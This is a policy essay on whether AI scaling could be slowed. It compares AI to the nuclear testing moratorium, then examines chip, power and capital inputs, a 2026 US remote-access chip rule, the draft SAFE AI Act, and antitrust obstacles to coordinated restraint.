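The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, which partly tested the argument. The clearest loss since then was the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a secret material needed to refurbish a submarine warhead. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the responsible agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and nearly everyone who knew had retired or left. Relearning the process delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, to September 2008. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, including $23 million to develop a substitute.

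The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objects that the episode shows bad management, not a lack of expertise. GAO's findings support both views. The agency had lost the knowledge, but it knew this in 2000 and then opened the new factory a year late and neglected its pilot plant. With better planning, it might have avoided the delay. The loss was temporary in either case and cost little by the standards of a nuclear arsenal.

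George Miller, a former director of Livermore whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed, warned Congress in March 1992 against further limits on testing because expertise and judgement might erode. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025), Miller concludes that tests are not currently necessary and that designers understand the weapons better than they did when they could explode them. Their computers are now ten million times as powerful, and laboratory experiments have replaced many of the adjustable numbers in the old programs. Miller helped create the programme he is praising, but his testimony is more persuasive because it contradicts his own earlier forecast.

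He still sees two dangers that fit the 1995 argument. The skills needed for major changes to a warhead have atrophied, and designers may become overconfident. A break in testing from 1958 to 1961 made designers overconfident in their programs, and a later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected many weapons.

Thirty years without tests therefore made new weapons harder to design but did not eliminate the existing ones. The decision to stop testing can also be reversed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) notes that the moratorium is voluntary and that the government has kept the ability to resume testing in Nevada. In autumn 2025 President Trump announced a plan to resume testing, though CBS News reported that he had not said what kind of test he meant.

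Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, looks beyond skill and argues that lasting disarmament means dismantling a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions. The Common Dreams opinion article *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* says that people stop using a technology once it is no longer useful, so nobody needs to force it out of existence. That describes supersonic airliners well, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to slow AI, because AI has hundreds of millions of users.

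Training a leading AI model also takes judgement that engineers learn on the job. But several rival laboratories have people with this skill, and it would take years to fade. A finished model is a file, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it even after everyone who trained it has retired. Developers have already published many of these files. Withdrawing the inputs to the next model would work much faster than waiting for people to forget how to make one.

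### The inputs to AI scaling

The timings in this table are rough estimates, based on how long data centres take to build and how long contracts last.

| Input | Who could withdraw it | How soon growth would slow | What would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the governments that license exports | Months | Work on chips already installed |
| Power | Utilities, grid operators and local governments | About two years, for sites not yet started | Existing sites, and those with their own generators |
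| Capital | The large cloud companies, lenders and shareholders | Months for new orders, years for signed leases | Services that customers pay for |
| Permission | National and local governments | As soon as a rule takes effect | Development in other countries |
| Expectation | No single group | Days in financial markets, longer in construction | Purchases justified by current sales |

Withdrawing an input slows the growth of computing power long before it reduces the amount in use. The world's total roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the computing power at the end of that year was new. Chips improve by 49 percent a year for the same money. If companies spend *s* times as much on chips the next year, and few old chips wear out, the total grows by a factor of

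*G* = 1 + (2/3) × 1.49 × *s* ≈ 1 + *s*.

Computing power doubles if companies keep their spending unchanged, and still grows by 50% if they cut it in half. It stops growing only if they buy nothing, and even then a laboratory could train a larger model by taking chips from other work.

Methods would also keep improving. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 16 months, as it once did in image recognition, a laboratory with a fixed supply of compute gets the equivalent of about 1.7 times as much each year. Under the 2022 scaling formula, the loss above the floor would then fall by about 8 percent a year, compared with about 28 percent if training compute also kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently. A freeze on training compute would therefore remove most of the progress in loss. The remaining progress could be faster than this estimate, because AI systems now help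 to find better methods, or slower, because researchers need chips to test them.

The experience of the weapons laboratories suggests that spending would also shift. When the laboratories could no longer explode bombs, the government paid for supercomputers and lasers instead, and understanding improved. AI companies that could not buy more chips would have a strong reason to spend more on getting better results from the chips they had.

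Restricting electricity would take longer to slow AI scaling than restricting chips, because refusing to connect a new data centre to the grid doesn't affect those already running. Some developers can also avoid the grid by buying turbines such as Boom Supersonic's. Funding can disappear faster, but the loans behind Anthropic's data centres run for years, and the lenders want the buildings in use.

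Unlike the other inputs, the expectation that AI scaling will continue is not something anyone can decide to withdraw. It might collapse if a borrower defaulted or an expensive model disappointed its buyers. That would affect the largest projects most, but a cloud company with paying customers waiting would still have reason to order chips.

### The American rule on remote access to chips

The US government has restricted shipments of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies have been able to rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule intended to keep companies from getting around the restrictions this way (BIS 2026).

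The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains how the rule works. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of the chips in a large data centre. Linked sites count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several buildings.

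The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the threat mainly concerns chips they may want to buy later. The government's guidance in May was more lenient. It did not require legitimate operators to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

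Governments can also relax restrictions quickly. In January 2026 the same agency had made it easier to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The November rule also removed a restriction on exporting the files that contain AI models. The government had issued that restriction in January 2025 but announced four months later that it would not enforce it.

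The best evidence that the rule could affect the pace of AI development comes from Moonshot, a Chinese developer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to need 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If each release brought the same improvement as before, losing those chips would at least halve Moonshot's rate of progress, even if developers still shared a belief in scaling.

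This is a forecast, though, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has reason to emphasize the harm. Chinese developers are also losing access to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against it. The article attributes delays to models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 both to these defences and to the chip curbs. The rule was only a week old at the time, so it probably explains less of those delays than earlier shortages or the blocks on distillation do. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* likewise describes pressure from both the American government and American competitors.

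Slowing Moonshot doesn't necessarily slow AI worldwide. The rule doesn't reduce the number of chips that factories make, and companies elsewhere can buy the chips that Chinese customers would have used. To slow the development of the leading models, governments would have to limit the total supply of chips or restrict the leading developers.

### Attempts at joint restraint

The draft SAFE AI Act would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models do to third parties through unintended actions. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as one of three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

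Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, METR's time horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 860, or roughly five months of full-time work, if it kept doubling every 3.6 months. To enforce a limit on capability, the government would also need a precise way to measure it. METR's estimates have had such wide margins of error that a company could dispute almost any limit based on them. Training compute would be easier to measure, but a cap on it would miss improvements in method.

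Companies that tried to agree on a limit among themselves could break antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to raise prices or hold back better products. An agreement to slow AI could look like holding back better products. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. American courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, which similar public statements don't establish on their own. But even a weak lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise its leaders against speaking about a slowdown.

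Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that safety work did not have to wait for one. The two positions are compatible if the safety work is sharing test methods, but promising to delay a product carries much more legal risk. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

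The chip industry had a similar antitrust problem in the 1980s, and Congress gave its research consortia partial protection. That protection was easier to justify because the companies wanted to cooperate to bring out better products sooner. A limit imposed by law would avoid much of this problem, since a company that obeys a regulation has not made a private agreement with its competitors.

### The case for slowing down and the case against

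Supporters of restraint argue that developers can't yet establish what their models might do. Anthropic has admitted that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A slower pace would give researchers more time to improve the tests and governments more time to write rules. Supporters also point out that a government can end an unnecessary delay but can't recall a model once its weights are public. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be another reason to act early.

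The first objection is that delay has victims too. If AI helps researchers find a treatment, the patients who would have received it during the delay go without. Suppose a year's delay costs the world benefits worth *B* and reduces the chance of a disaster costing *D* by an amount *r*. The delay is worthwhile if

*r* × *D* > *B*.

If the harm from the disaster (*D*) would be 100 times the benefits lost to the delay (*B*), the reduction in the disaster's probability (*r*) has to exceed one percentage point for the delay to be worthwhile. People who agree about *B* and *D* can still disagree about *r*, because it depends on what researchers and governments would do with the extra year. If they would do little with it, the delay would only postpone the danger.

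Rivals who continue could make *r* smaller still, or negative if the careful developers stop and the careless ones take the lead. This is the strongest argument against one company pausing alone, and Anthropic used it when it dropped its promise to do so. The argument is weaker against a limit on all American developers, because they have the best models and their foreign competitors have less access to chips after the November rule. A country with a clear lead can give up some of it to be more careful. But it has to know how large the lead is, and Chinese developers could shorten it by finding better methods or making more of their own chips.

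A pause in training could also end with a sudden jump. If chipmakers kept selling at the same rate, the world's computing power would double each year, and after two years developers could resume training with four times as much. Limiting chips as well would prevent this, but it would also restrict services people already use.

Verification is the hardest practical problem. Radar can detect the missile launches that a flight-test ban would have prohibited, but a training run takes place inside a building. Inspectors can find a gigawatt data centre from its size and power supply and count the chips delivered to it, but from outside they can't easily tell whether those chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Even Epoch AI couldn't say in mid-2026 whether anyone had trained a model larger than Grok 4. An agreement on the number of chips would therefore be easier to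 check than one on how companies use them, and one not to improve methods would be almost impossible to check.

### Changing beliefs and changing incentives

An antitrust waiver would mainly change executives' beliefs about each other, by letting them share what they intend. That could be enough in an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it expected the others to, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would keep scaling anyway. Public statements and voluntary safety policies also mainly change beliefs, and the lawsuit against the four companies makes even these riskier.

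The draft SAFE AI Act would change companies' incentives. Liability would make a reckless release more expensive whatever competitors do, and an enforced limit on capabilities would remove the reward for exceeding it. The Act could also change companies' beliefs about each other, because a company that knows government evaluators are working inside its rivals has more reason to expect them to comply. Neither effect would extend abroad unless other governments adopted similar rules.

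The remote-access rule works differently, by making it harder for Chinese companies to get chips, whatever they believe or want. It gives American developers no direct reason to slow down. It could make slowing down safer for them by weakening their competitors, but it could also make a later agreement with China harder, because Chinese officials might suspect that any proposed limit was another attempt to keep their companies behind.
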